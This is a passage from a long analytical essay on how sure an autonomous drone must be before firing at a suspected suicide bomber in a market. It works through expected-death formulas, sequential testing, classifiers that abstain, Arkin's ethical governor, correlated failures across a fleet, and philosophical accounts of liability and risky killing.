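A large c can also rule out a shot. The missile in Kabul killed nine people besides the driver. If c is 9, N is 20 and s is 0.5, the threshold is 91%. If s is 0.33, as in the earlier missile example, firing is never worthwhile. But the people directing the Kabul strike had misjudged who was nearby, so they would have used a much lower c.

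The formula assumes that a failed shot leaves the explosion as deadly as before. If a failed shot makes the bomb go off early and kill only M people, s × N becomes N − (1 − s) × M. If N is 20, s is 0.1 and M is 10, the threshold falls from 50% to 12.5%.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives no weight to the life of a real bomber. This makes little difference to the choice between firing and holding fire, since a suicide bomber who detonates dies anyway. It matters more if another option, such as an arrest, might save both him and the crowd.

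The formula also treats a death that the drone causes as no worse than one it fails to prevent. Anyone who disagrees can multiply the deaths caused by the shot by a weight w, which changes the threshold:

p > w × (1 + c) ÷ (w + s × N)

How large the weight w should be is a moral question. In the example with N at 20 and s at 0.5, a weight of 10 raises the threshold from 14% to 75%, and a weight of 20 rules out every shot.

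Some engineers would let software calculate similar weights. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025), partly funded by the US Department of Defense, describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon that meets an armoured formation. The weapon's situation has one score for "force protection", roughly the military advantage of attacking, and another for proportionality. The software weights each score according to how it varies across simulated situations, then uses the weighted total to rank two scenarios by how suitable they are for using the weapon.

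Two methods that used only simulation data gave force protection weights of 0.54 and 0.50, and both ranked the first scenario higher. A third method, which compared the data with a human expert's expectations, gave force protection a weight of 0.07 and ranked the second scenario higher. The ranking reverses at a weight of about 0.46, so a fairly small drop in either of the first two weights would have reversed it.

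Akay and colleagues take the reversal as a reason to include human judgment. Their basic idea is that casualties should get less weight if they are high in all scenarios, because they then vary little. This is reasonable for choosing between options that would kill equally many people, but it is a problem if an autonomous weapon uses the method to decide whether to fire, as they also suggest it could. The weapon would then give casualties less weight when every available attack would kill many people.

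Errors in p are a more practical difficulty. In the US Air Force test, the program's confidence was about 90%, but it was right about 25% of the time. If s were 0.1, the threshold would be 50%, so a drone that used 90% as p would fire. Because the true probability is 25%, each shot would save 0.5 lives on average and take 1.25.

These errors do the most damage in large crowds. Suppose a drone scans 100,000 shoppers, one of whom is a bomber, and wrongly puts p above 14% for one in every thousand harmless people. It will kill about 100 wrongly targeted people and 50 bystanders, and it might save 20 people.

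### The value of a second look

The drone may also be able to look again before deciding. Suppose p is 0.3 and s is 0.5, while N is still 20 and c is still 0.5. Firing now results in 4.2 expected deaths, and holding fire results in 6. Suppose a closer look would settle whether the man is about to detonate a bomb.

If he is harmless, the drone holds fire and nobody dies. If he is a bomber, there is some chance h that he detonates during the look and kills 20 people. Otherwise the drone fires, and an average of 10.5 people die, because half of such shots fail and some hit bystanders. The expected number of deaths from looking first is

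0.3 × (20h + 10.5 × (1 − h)) = 3.15 + 2.85h

Looking first is the best of the three options if h is below about 37%. If the look took no time, it would reduce expected deaths from 4.2 to 3.15. Decision theorists call this reduction of 1.05 the value of the information.

As p rises, looking again saves fewer harmless people and gives more bombers time to detonate. The last column of this table gives the longest look worth taking if bombers wait 60 seconds on average and are equally likely to detonate at any moment.

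| p | Fire now | Hold fire | Look first | Look if h is below | Longest look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 4 | 2.1 + 1.9h | 63% | 60 seconds |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 6 | 3.15 + 2.85h | 37% | 28 seconds |
| 0.5 | 6 | 10 | 5.25 + 4.75h | 16% | 10 seconds |
| 0.7 | 7.8 | 14 | 7.35 + 6.65h | 7% | 4 seconds |
| 0.9 | 9.6 | 18 | 9.45 + 8.55h | 2% | 1 second |

A real bomber would be more likely to detonate at the stalls than on the way there, so looking again is safer while he is still far from them. But flying lower to get a better picture might alarm him and make him detonate sooner, and h has to include that risk.

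Most looks leave some uncertainty. Suppose a second sensor gives an alarm for 90% of bombers and 10% of harmless people. With p at 0.3, an alarm raises it to 79%, so the drone fires, and no alarm lowers it to 5%, so the drone holds fire. Looking with this sensor results in about 3.5 + 2.6h expected deaths, so it is worthwhile only if h is below about 26%.

Looking again has no value if the drone would fire whatever the sensor reported. If p is 50% and the sensor is right three times in four, its report will change p to either 75% or 25%. Both are above the 14% threshold for firing, so the look would only give the bomber more time. A low threshold can therefore make further checks seem pointless, even when they would provide real evidence.

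### When to stop looking

A drone can often observe a target several times before deciding whether to fire. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, by the statistician Abraham Wald (1945), examines how to decide when to stop collecting evidence. It defines a sequential test as one that allows three decisions after each observation: accept the hypothesis, reject it, or make another observation. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces Wald's work to a question that Friedman and W. Allen Wallis encountered as wartime analysts for the US government.

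Wald's best-known test multiplies the likelihood ratios of the observations as they come in and stops when the product reaches an upper or lower limit. The limits depend on the error rates the user will tolerate. For 1% false positives and 5% false negatives, they are about 95 and 1/20. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

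These limits would not be safe firing thresholds in a market, because they don't account for the base rate. If the man started with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a bomber, evidence that multiplied the odds by 95 would raise it to only about 9%, which is below even the 14% threshold. The test also assumes that observations are independent, but successive video frames are not. Taking another measurement is also riskier with a bomber than with a batch of factory parts, because the bomber may act in the meantime.

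Dynamic programming can take the bomber's actions into account by working backwards from the last moment at which a shot could help. At that moment, the drone should fire if p is above 14%. A second earlier, it should fire only if that is better than looking for one more second and then deciding. If looks are informative and the risk of an immediate explosion is low, the threshold should start high and fall to 14% as time runs out. A drone with a fixed threshold of 14% would shoot people it would have ruled out as bombers after looking for a few more seconds.

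Gaver, Glazebrook and Jacobs, in *Search for a Malevolent Needle in a Benign Haystack*, calculated how long an aircraft should look at each vessel when searching the sea for one small boat carrying explosives. In their main example, the aircraft classifies a vessel correctly half the time after three minutes and 90% of the time after six. The attacker waits six hours on average before detonating. If the aircraft judges a vessel hostile, it follows that vessel until someone takes over, and cannot search for others in the meantime.

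In this example, looking for too long did less harm than looking too briefly. Gaver and colleagues also tried a version in which the attacker chooses between targets of different value. When the attacker came across targets 15 times as often, the chance of stopping the attack fell from 92% to 50% in one typical case, but the best length for a look was still about five minutes.

Their result does not apply directly to the market. A look of a few minutes does little harm if an attacker waits for hours, but the man in the coat may reach the stalls in seconds. On the other hand, a false positive in their model wastes time but kills nobody. If the aircraft sank every vessel it judged hostile, longer looks would be better.

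### Refusing to classify

Software can also withhold an answer when no answer is probable enough. C. K. Chow worked out when it should do so in papers from 1957 and 1970, which *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites. The 1957 paper was about machines that recognise written characters. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a simple case of Chow's rule. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for withholding one, the software should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answer "no" when it is below 20%, and withhold an answer in between.

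In the market, firing at a harmless man adds 1.5 expected deaths compared with the correct choice. Failing to fire at a bomber adds 9.5, since the shot would have saved 10 people on average and killed 0.5. If refusing added 0.5 expected deaths, the drone should fire when the probability that the man is a bomber is above 67%, hold fire when it is below 5%, and refuse in between. If refusing added more than about 1.3, the drone should never refuse.

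A fixed penalty for refusing to decide suits a mail-sorting machine that can pass a smudged address to a clerk, but a drone has to do something while it waits for an answer. If an operator can take over within seconds, a refusal is a kind of second look. Otherwise it is the same as holding fire, and 20 people die whenever the man is a bomber. An engineer who left refusals out of a drone's error rate would make the drone look safer than it is.

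*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities it uses are exactly right, which is impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites findings by Fumera and colleagues that the rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly wrong, and that a separate threshold for each class can help. Small errors matter less because the decision depends only on which side of a threshold the probability is on. For example, confusing 88% with 96% does no harm if the threshold is 80%.

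*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that the best rule for refusing can be written in terms of the gap between the network's probabilities and the true ones. A network should therefore refuse when its estimate is far off, but its confidence score does not show when that is the case.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the most detailed proposal for building ethical limits into an autonomous weapon in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He hypothesizes that robots can behave more ethically on the battlefield than soldiers now do. His "ethical governor", named after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits, is a program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out.

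The governor lets an attack go ahead only if it passes every step of this procedure:

1. Commanders have authorised lethal force, there is a military need for it, and someone has accepted responsibility.
2. The certainty that the target is a combatant is above a threshold set before the mission.
3. No prohibition applies. Prohibitions come from the laws of war, such as the protection of hospitals, or from the orders for the mission, such as a boundary around the area of operations.
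4. At least one rule of engagement requires an attack on this kind of target.
5. Some combination of weapon and release position keeps the expected damage to civilians and buildings within the limit for a target of this importance. The governor picks the combination that does the least harm.

If any step fails, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the operator or the planning software.

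Arkin and two colleagues tested a prototype governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a place to drop a bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

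The governor's prohibitions are absolute, so an estimate of the lives at stake cannot outweigh the protection of a hospital, as it could in the firing formula. The governor also records which rule stopped an attack, so its decisions are easier to check. These are advantages when the facts are clear, as with a hospital marked on a map.

They help much less with the man in the coat, because the doubt about him is factual. Step 2 needs a probability that he is a legitimate target, and Arkin's team described accurate identification as a major assumption of the research. If the recognition software gives a wrong figure of 95%, the governor will accept it. For a suspected bomber, Step 2 would also need p, the probability that he is about to detonate a bomb, rather than the probability that he belongs to a class such as "combatant".

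Step 5 requires a value for s. The prototype used invented figures for each weapon's chance of destroying the target, such as 20% for one type of missile against a small convoy. But the governor never multiplies this chance by its certainty about the target. Suppose p is 0.95, s is 0.02, N is 20 and c is 0.5. The certainty about the man exceeds a 90% threshold, and the danger to bystanders may be within the limit. Yet the shot would save 0.38 lives on average and take 0.55. Designers could add the firing formula as a further step, but they would still have to supply its inputs.

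Arkin called the first steps of this work "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in the summary of his longer technical report, which Schneier on Security reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008).

Engineers are still developing similar programs, mostly for civilian machines. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes how to turn social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules into limits that software enforces while a system is running. The software steers the system to keep it in states that comply with the rules. To do that, it must be able to determine which state the system is in.

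A recent governor for a simulated robot arm shows what happens when it does not. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a language model to judge whether a written description of a task was ethically acceptable. The governor turns the model's answer into a risk score and moves the arm to a safe position if the score reaches a threshold:

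risk = 0.6 × probability that the task is unsafe + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

The model was correct in about 73% of cases. It judged 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable cases, about a third, to be acceptable. That is too many for a conservative safety filter, although Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe the model's behaviour as consistent with one. During training, its errors on new examples grew while those on the training examples shrank, a sign that it was memorising the training examples.

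The risk score itself is flawed because its last two terms partly cancel out. When the model is less sure, "uncertainty", defined as 1 minus the probability of the likelier answer, rises, but the variance of the two probabilities falls. The governor also works only from the text, so a mistake in the description would carry over into the score.

### When the probabilities are poorly known

Often nobody can give a single figure for p. Suppose analysts can say only that it is between 5% and 40%. With N at 20, s at 0.5 and c at 0.5, the expected number of deaths is between 1.95 and 5.1 if the weapon fires, and between 1 and 8 if it holds fire.

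One response is to use an average. If the analysts think the intelligence is equally likely to be good, which would make p 60%, or worthless, which would make p about zero, the average is 30%. For the choice between firing now and holding fire, this is no different from a well-established 30%. But here the drone's operators could find out which figure is right by phoning to check the source, so the call may be worth making even if it takes time.

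Another response is to prepare for the worst, but rules that do this can lead to opposite decisions. If the rule is to minimise expected deaths in the worst case, the drone fires, because firing leads to at most 5.1 expected deaths and holding fire to as many as 8. The drone holds fire under a rule that allows killing only if it would save lives even at the lowest plausible p, since that is 5%, below the 14% threshold.

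The first of these rules has an absurd consequence. Suppose the drone's software has no information about a shopper, so p could be anything from 0 to 100%. The worst result of firing is 10.5 deaths and the worst result of holding fire is 20, so the rule requires the drone to fire. The drone would therefore kill more people in the market if its designers knew less about them. Under the rule based on the lowest plausible p, a drone with no evidence would never fire, but some bombings would happen that a drone with more evidence could have prevented.

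The same uncertainty affects s. If ten comparable cases show only that s is between 0.19 and 0.81, the threshold for p could be anywhere from 31% down to 9%. If p is known only to be between 5% and 40%, the formula cannot determine whether to fire. Designers should then look for better evidence or openly choose which mistakes they prefer, instead of putting a single guess into the formula.

### The same mistake across a fleet

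The calculations so far have treated each shot separately. But an army that buys a thousand drones will probably run the same software on all of them. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that if one weapon has a flaw, others of the same type may have it too, so large numbers could fail at once. He names hacking, enemy deception, unexpected surroundings and software errors as possible causes.

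Suppose that a thousand drones each encounter a harmless person, and each has a 1% chance of killing that person by mistake. If the errors are independent, about 10 people will die, and the chance of more than 20 deaths is less than 2 in 1,000. Now suppose instead that a shared flaw has a 1% chance of making every drone fire, perhaps because a new style of padded coat has come into fashion. The average is still 10 deaths, but there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that a thousand people do.

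The firing formula gives the same answer in both cases because it uses only averages. Testing does not easily distinguish the two cases either. A large trial would probably reveal some mistakes if the errors were independent, but probably none if the drones shared the flaw, because nobody would be wearing the new coat yet. An opponent who discovered how to deceive one drone could deceive the rest.

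Scharre argues that the damage a failing weapon can do depends partly on how long someone takes to notice the failure and stop it. If a human must approve each attack, that person can refuse further attacks once something looks wrong. An autonomous weapon might keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition. His argument does not depend on how advanced such weapons are, though they barely existed when he wrote.

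The failure can take a long time to notice. The Pentagon took 19 days to admit that everyone killed in the Kabul strike was a civilian. If a fleet with a shared flaw killed five harmless people a day, 95 would die in that time. Commanders could reduce this risk by making every drone hold fire after the first shot until investigators had examined the result. Where bombers are rare, such a pause would probably lead to few deaths.

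People share mistakes too, as the checkpoint shootings suggest, but software has an advantage because engineers who find a flaw can correct it in every drone at once. That makes testing more valuable for a fleet than for a single weapon. A test that saved 0.01 lives per shot would save ten people over a thousand shots.

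## How sure one must be to kill

The formula for minimising expected deaths can allow a drone to fire at the man in the heavy coat even when p is only 14%, which means he is probably harmless. Most people believe that nobody may shoot such a man, and many would still believe it after checking the arithmetic.

Philosophers who share this belief usually explain it in terms of rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two ways to justify killing someone. He may be liable to be killed, meaning he has no right against it in the circumstances, usually because he is responsible for an unjust threat to others. A man who is about to blow up a crowd is liable on almost any view. Otherwise, killing him may be the lesser evil. In a famous example, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one workman.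 Many people think she may divert it. But the workman keeps his right to life, so diverting the trolley must prevent something much worse than his death, and a small net saving of lives would not be enough.

Nobody watching the market knows which justification a shot would need. A bomber would be liable to be killed, but killing a harmless man could be justified only as a lesser evil. Under the 14% rule, any net saving of lives is enough. If the shots had to save five people for every innocent person they killed, as in the trolley example, the threshold would rise from 14% to 50%.

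### Whether the facts or the evidence decide

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *The basis of moral liability to defensive killing*, ties liability to what a person has done. For the man in the market, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person loses his right not to be killed only by being responsible for an unjust threat.
2. A harmless man is responsible for no threat, and a sensor reading cannot change that.
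3. Killing him therefore violates his right, however strong the evidence against him.

McMahan illustrates this with a homeowner who hears on the news that a murderer has escaped from prison. His innocent identical twin breaks down near her house and rings the bell to ask for a phone. She takes him for the murderer and aims a shotgun at him. Nobody could blame her for the mistake, but McMahan thinks the twin is permitted to kill her to save himself. She chose to risk killing an innocent person, so it is fairer for her to suffer for her bad luck than for him to. By the same reasoning, a harmless man in the market could defend himself against the drone, and perhaps against its operator.

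This is hard to accept if the operator had a duty to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variation in which the homeowner's evidence indicates that the man at the door will murder her child. Parents are plausibly required to protect their children, so it seems unfair to treat her as a gambler who must accept her losses. A police officer guarding a crowd is in much the same position.

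McMahan's supporters can answer that the evidence-relative standard determines what the officer should do, while the fact-relative standard determines whether the man has a complaint and whether his family is owed compensation. This answer is convincing, but it means the fact-relative standard cannot supply a threshold for p. It can only explain why a mistaken shot still wrongs the victim, and so why the threshold should be high.

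Renée Jorgensen Bolinger argues that some reasonable mistakes do not violate the victim's rights. Everyone is entitled to a fair share of protection from unjust harm, and people can protect themselves only by relying on signs of danger. A community may therefore treat certain acts, such as pointing a gun, as signals of an attack. Someone who points a realistic toy gun at a stranger is not wronged if the stranger defends himself.

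Harmless people differ in how easily they can avoid looking dangerous. An old man may wear a heavy coat because he feels the cold, and a foreigner may not understand a shouted order. Bolinger responds by counting only signals that people can avoid without some of them bearing an unfair burden. A fake suicide vest would probably count. Usman Khan, whom police shot on London Bridge, could not have complained that his vest was only an imitation. A heavy coat would not count, even if bombers wore heavy coats much more often than other people do. On this view, shooting a man can wrong him even when p is high, if nothing he did gave others permission to treat him as an attacker.

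#### Bombers who are not to blame

A high p also does not establish that the target is liable to be killed. Armed groups have sometimes sent children, or people acting under threats, to carry bombs. Such a person may be about to kill a crowd without being responsible in the way McMahan's view requires for liability.

In a philosophical example, a terrorist has secretly rigged a man's phone so that his next call will detonate a bomb. McMahan thinks the caller is not liable to be killed, because he had no reason to suspect that using his phone was dangerous. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued more broadly that someone who will otherwise kill an innocent person may be killed, even if he is not acting at all. Her critics objected that, by her reasoning, a falling stone would violate rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she could avoid this by restricting her view to moral agents,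 but that the view would still have trouble ruling out the killing of innocent people who merely block someone's escape.

If McMahan is right, shooting an unwitting carrier requires a lesser-evil justification, which may exist in a crowded market. With N at 20 and s at 0.5, the shot would kill the carrier and save ten people on average. With N at 5.5 and the same s, it would save fewer than three on average, and many people who would divert the trolley might hesitate to shoot.

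### Why a fixed threshold is difficult to defend

Deontologists hold that some acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would produce better results. Many allow such a killing only to avert a rare catastrophe. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith asked how anyone who believes this could accept even a small risk of killing an innocent person to save a single life. Since a defender can seldom be certain that an attacker isn't innocent, the belief seems to rule out most self-defence, as well as any shot in the market.

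One solution is to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, as for criminal punishment. Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, concludes that this approach faces insurmountable obstacles. Jackson and Smith raised a problem that makes such a threshold awkward. Suppose the threshold is 90%, and two men with no connection to each other are each 94% likely to be bombers. An officer may shoot either of them. But the probability that both are bombers is only about 88%, so if she treats the two shots as a single act, she may not fire them.

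A defender of the threshold can reply that rights belong to individuals. Each man can object to being shot when he might be innocent, but neither has a further objection to both shots being fired. This reply works well for an officer with two suspects, but less well for an army that sets the threshold for a fleet of drones. If the drones kill a thousand people who are each 95% likely to be bombers, about 50 of the dead will be harmless. The army can predict this when it sets the threshold, although it can't say who the 50 will be.

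A fixed threshold also leaves out what is at stake. Criminal courts can require near certainty partly because the crime is over and an acquittal rarely leads to a death soon afterward. In the market, waiting for the same certainty might result in five deaths or fifty, and it would be strange to use the same threshold for both numbers.

The legal scholar Adil Haque has defended a compromise for soldiers. They must at least reasonably believe that the person is a fighter, even when they are in danger themselves. How much more certainty they should seek depends on the risks of waiting. Such a minimum captures the conviction about the probably harmless man better than the formula does. It is weakest in cases just below the line. If p is 49% and a thousand people are in danger, no one may use lethal force. Defenders of the minimum can allow an exception for catastrophes, but then they need to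 explain how many deaths make a catastrophe.

### Lazar on risky killing

Seth Lazar prefers to incorporate deontological values into decision theory, and argues in *Duty and Doubt* that the theory's basic principles need not deter deontologists. His most distinctive proposal is that the wrongness of killing an innocent person itself depends on how likely that person was to be innocent.

Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, starts with two cases in which a demolition worker, Allie, demolishes a building and kills Bruce, who is trapped inside. In the first, she believes there is a 1% chance that someone is in the building. In the second, she hears a voice and puts the chance at 80%. Most philosophers would say that she is more to blame in the second case but that, in light of all the facts, she has done the same wrong in both. Lazar thinks the second killing wrongs Bruce more. He extends this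 view to mistaken identity with two cases in which Allie blows up a building because she thinks a man on its roof may be a sniper firing at a rally. The man is in fact holding a camera. In one case, she has a radio report and a telescope and is 99% sure that he is a sniper. In the other, she sees him only dimly and is 20% sure.

The first of his two reasons is disrespect. By going ahead at 80%, Allie shows that she values an innocent life at no more than 1.25 times the profit from the demolition, whereas going ahead at 1% shows only that she values it at no more than 100 times the profit. Likewise, whoever sets the drone's threshold at 14% shows that they consider killing an innocent person no worse than failing to save one.

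His second reason is security, by which he means being safe from wrongful harm without relying on luck. Someone who acts on an 80% risk shows that she would also act on any lower risk, so other people need more luck to be safe from her. A drone's threshold is a written version of this readiness to act on risk. Everyone who walks through the market is exposed to it, including people the drone never shoots.

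Lazar argues that this concerns the wrong done to the victim and not only the killer's blame, since even a blameless killer can wrong someone. If someone secretly gave Allie a drug that made her reckless, she might be blameless for acting on an 80% risk, but she would still have treated Bruce's life as nearly worthless. One objection is that a murderer who plays Russian roulette with a victim seems to do the same wrong however many bullets are in the gun. Lazar answers that if the gun had 1,000 chambers, loading 999 of them would surely be worse than loading one. He suspects that the murderous intention is so bad that it hides the difference in ordinary cases.

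Lazar's purely illustrative numbers show the effect on the threshold. He gives killing an innocent person a disvalue of 100 if the killer was certain that the victim was innocent, falling steadily to 50 if the killer was certain that the victim was liable. Shooting an innocent man who seemed 50% likely to be liable then has a disvalue of 75. Multiplying by the 50% chance that he is innocent gives an expected disvalue of 37.5, compared with 50 if killing an innocent person always had a disvalue of 100.

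Suppose that the drone's shot endangers no bystanders, that N is 20 and s is 0.5, and that killing someone known to be innocent is ten times as bad as failing to save an innocent person. If every killing of an innocent person had this weight, the threshold would be 50%. With Lazar's discount, it falls to about 44%. Under his principle, low-confidence shots are harder to justify than high-confidence ones, but killing under uncertainty is easier to justify than it would be with a fixed weight of ten. Lazar intends this because he wants to avoid sliding into pacifism.

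The account is less satisfactory when the killer's confidence is badly calibrated. Lazar uses the probability that the killer sincerely and sanely believed, even if a reasonable person would have believed something else. The US Air Force program mentioned earlier reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time. For Lazar, a commander who sincerely trusted the 90% would do a lesser wrong to each innocent victim than one who knew about the 25%. That may be true of the commander's attitude, but it does nothing for the victims and gives an army no reason to test its software. The argument needs an additional duty to find out whether the stated confidence is accurate.

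Lazar (2015) applies the principle to war to explain why killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers. Even if some soldiers are innocent in the philosophers' sense, a person in civilian clothes is much more likely to be innocent, so killing him is morally riskier. The principle therefore protects a man in a market with no uniform or visible weapon more strongly than it protects a soldier.

### When the crowd is large

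If killing is worse than failing to save by any finite amount, a large enough crowd can outweigh the difference. With a weight of ten, s at 0.5 and c at 0.5, a 30% suspicion justifies a shot when the bomb would kill more than 80 people, and a 14% suspicion justifies one when the bomb would kill nearly 200. The average suicide bombing in Israel killed between five and six people, so this reasoning would almost never permit shooting a probably harmless man in an ordinary market.

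Letting the number of lives at stake decide how sure one must be has an uncomfortable consequence for much larger attacks. If a weapon could kill 30,000 people, a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that someone had it would be enough to justify killing that person. A government that followed this rule could kill hundreds of innocent people, one after another, without ever finding the weapon. People who accept that numbers count can reply that such weak suspicions are never well measured, and that there is nearly always time to do something other than shoot. Both are good practical points, but they don't show what would be wrong with the killing if the figures were reliable and there were no time to do anything else.

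#### The German judgment on hijacked aircraft

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected this kind of arithmetic in February 2006. The Aviation Security Act, in force since 2005, had allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane if someone intended to use it against human lives and nothing else could stop it. The court struck the provision down. It held that a state treats passengers and crew as mere objects when it kills them to save people on the ground, and so violates their human dignity and right to life.

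The government's side had argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The court answered that a life has the same protection however short it will be. It also rejected the idea that people who board a plane agree in advance to being shot down. The state must protect the people on the ground, but only by lawful means.

Much of the judgment concerned what a minister could know. Pilots who gave evidence doubted that anyone on the ground could reliably establish what was happening on board. The cabin crew might be regaining control, or the hijacker might have changed his mind, and news of either would have to pass through several people before it reached the minister. German airspace is small, so the minister would have only minutes to decide. An effective order would often have to come before anyone could be sure it was necessary. In the terms of the market case, the minister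 would have a poor estimate of p and no time for a second look.

The court treated a plane with only hijackers on board differently. Shooting it down would not violate their dignity, because they would be suffering the consequences of their own choice and could end the danger by giving up. (It still struck down the rule for such planes, because the federal parliament had no power to let the armed forces use military weapons in this way.)

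A suspected bomber doesn't fit fully into either category. The passengers were certainly innocent, but the man in the coat may not be. If the police have strong evidence and turn out to be wrong, they have not knowingly used an innocent person to save others. At a threshold of 14%, suspects are much more like the passengers, because the authorities would know that most of the people they shot were harmless and would accept those deaths to save more lives on average. The judgment is therefore a serious argument against a low threshold, though it doesn't determine how high the threshold should be.

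Those who think the number of lives matters can object that the people on the ground have dignity too, and that the court protects 100 passengers but leaves perhaps thousands of others unprotected. The court's defenders have to say that killing someone differs in kind from failing to save him, and that a state may not kill some people to save others, however many it would save. Anyone who finds that too strict can still accept what the court said about the minister's knowledge, which would be a reason not to shoot even under the formula.

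### When the shot may not work

The question of how sure one must be applies to the effect of the shot as well as to the target. Many philosophers accept a success condition, on which defensive force is justified only if it has a reasonable chance of averting the threat. According to *The Vindication of Good Over Evil* (Husak 2018), Suzanne Uniacke holds that defenders cannot justify force as self-defence unless they believe it can fend off the threat to some extent.

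The Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman pointed out a problem with this condition in 2008. In one of his examples, gunmen who want to kill a man called Wayne have surrounded his shelter. He could shoot one or two of them, but the others would certainly kill him. Under the success condition he would have to die without firing, since shooting would cause harm and save nobody. *Honorable Survivors* discusses a similar case from Helen Frowe, in which a woman cannot stop a rapist but breaks his wrist while resisting, and hardly anyone thinks she does wrong.

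Statman keeps the success condition but widens what counts as success, so that the woman, who cannot prevent the rape, still succeeds in defending her honour by resisting. Joseph Bowen objects that this would permit too much harm. Others propose that resistance is a fitting protest against the wrong, even if it prevents nothing. Given the woman's case, a success condition limited to physical protection is probably false for victims who defend themselves.

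These examples do not show that a drone may take a hopeless shot. In them, the victim knows who the attacker is, the force harms only the attacker, and the honour at stake is the victim's own. These conditions may not hold in the market. Police who fire with almost no chance of saving the crowd are not resisting an attack on themselves, and the shoppers have not asked them to make a gesture on their behalf. If the man is harmless, the shot kills him and anyone standing behind him, which honour could hardly justify even if it might justify breaking a rapist's wrist.

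Perhaps a third party may sometimes defend someone's honour on her behalf. If the woman called for help, it would probably not be wrong for a bystander to injure her attacker, even if that could not stop the attack. But that case again involves a known attacker and nobody else in the line of fire. When a third party shoots under uncertainty, some form of the success condition still applies despite the counterexample.

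The lowest value of s that would justify a shot depends on the other values. This table gives it for when p is 90%. "Weight" is how many times worse it is to kill an innocent person than to fail to save one.

| | N = 5.5 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight 1, no bystanders at risk from the shot** | 2% | 0.6% |
| **Weight 1, c = 0.5** | 12% | 3% |
| **Weight 10, no bystanders at risk from the shot** | 20% | 6% |
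| **Weight 10, c = 0.5** | Never fire | 33% |

A one-in-five chance could therefore be reasonable for a carefully aimed bullet but far too low for a missile. "Reasonable chance" has no fixed value, and a designer who gave it one would repeat the mistake of setting a fixed threshold for p.

#### Gentler methods

The chance of success also matters when choosing between methods. Defensive force must be necessary, which normally means that no less harmful option would work. But a less harmful option may be less likely to work. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a victim can either kill his attacker, with a 90% chance of saving himself, or break the attacker's arm. He is permitted to kill if breaking the arm has only a 10% chance of saving him, but perhaps not if it has a 70% chance.

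A defender may also be responsible for having no gentler option. The same entry describes a victim who destroys his own Taser and can then stop his attacker only by shooting him. The killing then seems unlikely to count as necessary, and leaving the Taser at home on a day when he expected an attack looks almost as bad. Jonas Haeg argues that a culpable attacker cannot complain about a defender's earlier choices, but that an attacker who is not culpable can. A harmless man has a stronger complaint than either attacker. If an army sends a drone armed only with a missile to watch a market, it cannot easily defend a mistaken shot by saying the drone had no other weapon.

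### Whether a machine has to be surer

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, argues that robots could hold fire where soldiers would not. A soldier who waits to be certain may die, so he has a strong motive to shoot before he is sure. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait or move closer to avoid killing a harmless person, even if this gets it destroyed.

In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy's research office, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) argue that robots would be free of the stress, adrenaline and desire for revenge that lead soldiers to commit atrocities. They follow Arkin in thinking that the aim should be a robot that behaves better than soldiers do, not one that never makes a mistake.

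Moral theory also gives Arkin's argument some support. Several philosophers think that people may give their own lives more weight than a stranger's, and that this partly explains why they may kill in self-defence when the other person is not liable to be killed. The view is controversial because it is hard to explain why it would not also let a starving man eat a baby. If it is right, it excuses some shots by frightened soldiers but none by a machine, which has no interests of its own to favour, so a machine would have to be surer than a person in danger before killing.

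Arkin's argument is strongest at a checkpoint. The soldiers in Afghanistan who shot at approaching cars were mostly protecting themselves, and the people they killed turned out to be harmless. A robot guarding an empty stretch of road could let each car come right up to it, because if one in a thousand carried a bomb, the blast would destroy a machine instead of killing soldiers.

The argument that a machine can hold fire because it has no fear for itself is much weaker in the market case. The bomb threatens the shoppers, while the drone overhead is in little danger whether or not it fires. The reason to fire early is to protect the shoppers, many of whom could die if the drone waits. Where lack of fear does help, a remotely controlled drone has the same advantage, so it is not a reason to let software decide whether to fire.

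Commanders may not want a machine that sacrifices itself. Drones cost money, an enemy could exploit any delay before they fire, and troops nearby may depend on them. An army could therefore program its robots to defend themselves, and self-defense would again be a reason to shoot first. Lack of fear also does not improve identification. A fearless machine can mistake a back brace for a bomb, just as a frightened soldier can. Lin and colleagues concede that doing better than soldiers "appears to be a low standard to satisfy". A robot that killed 15 harmless drivers where soldiers had killed 30 would meet that standard. This would be a real gain, but the evidence for killing each of the 15 could still have been too weak.

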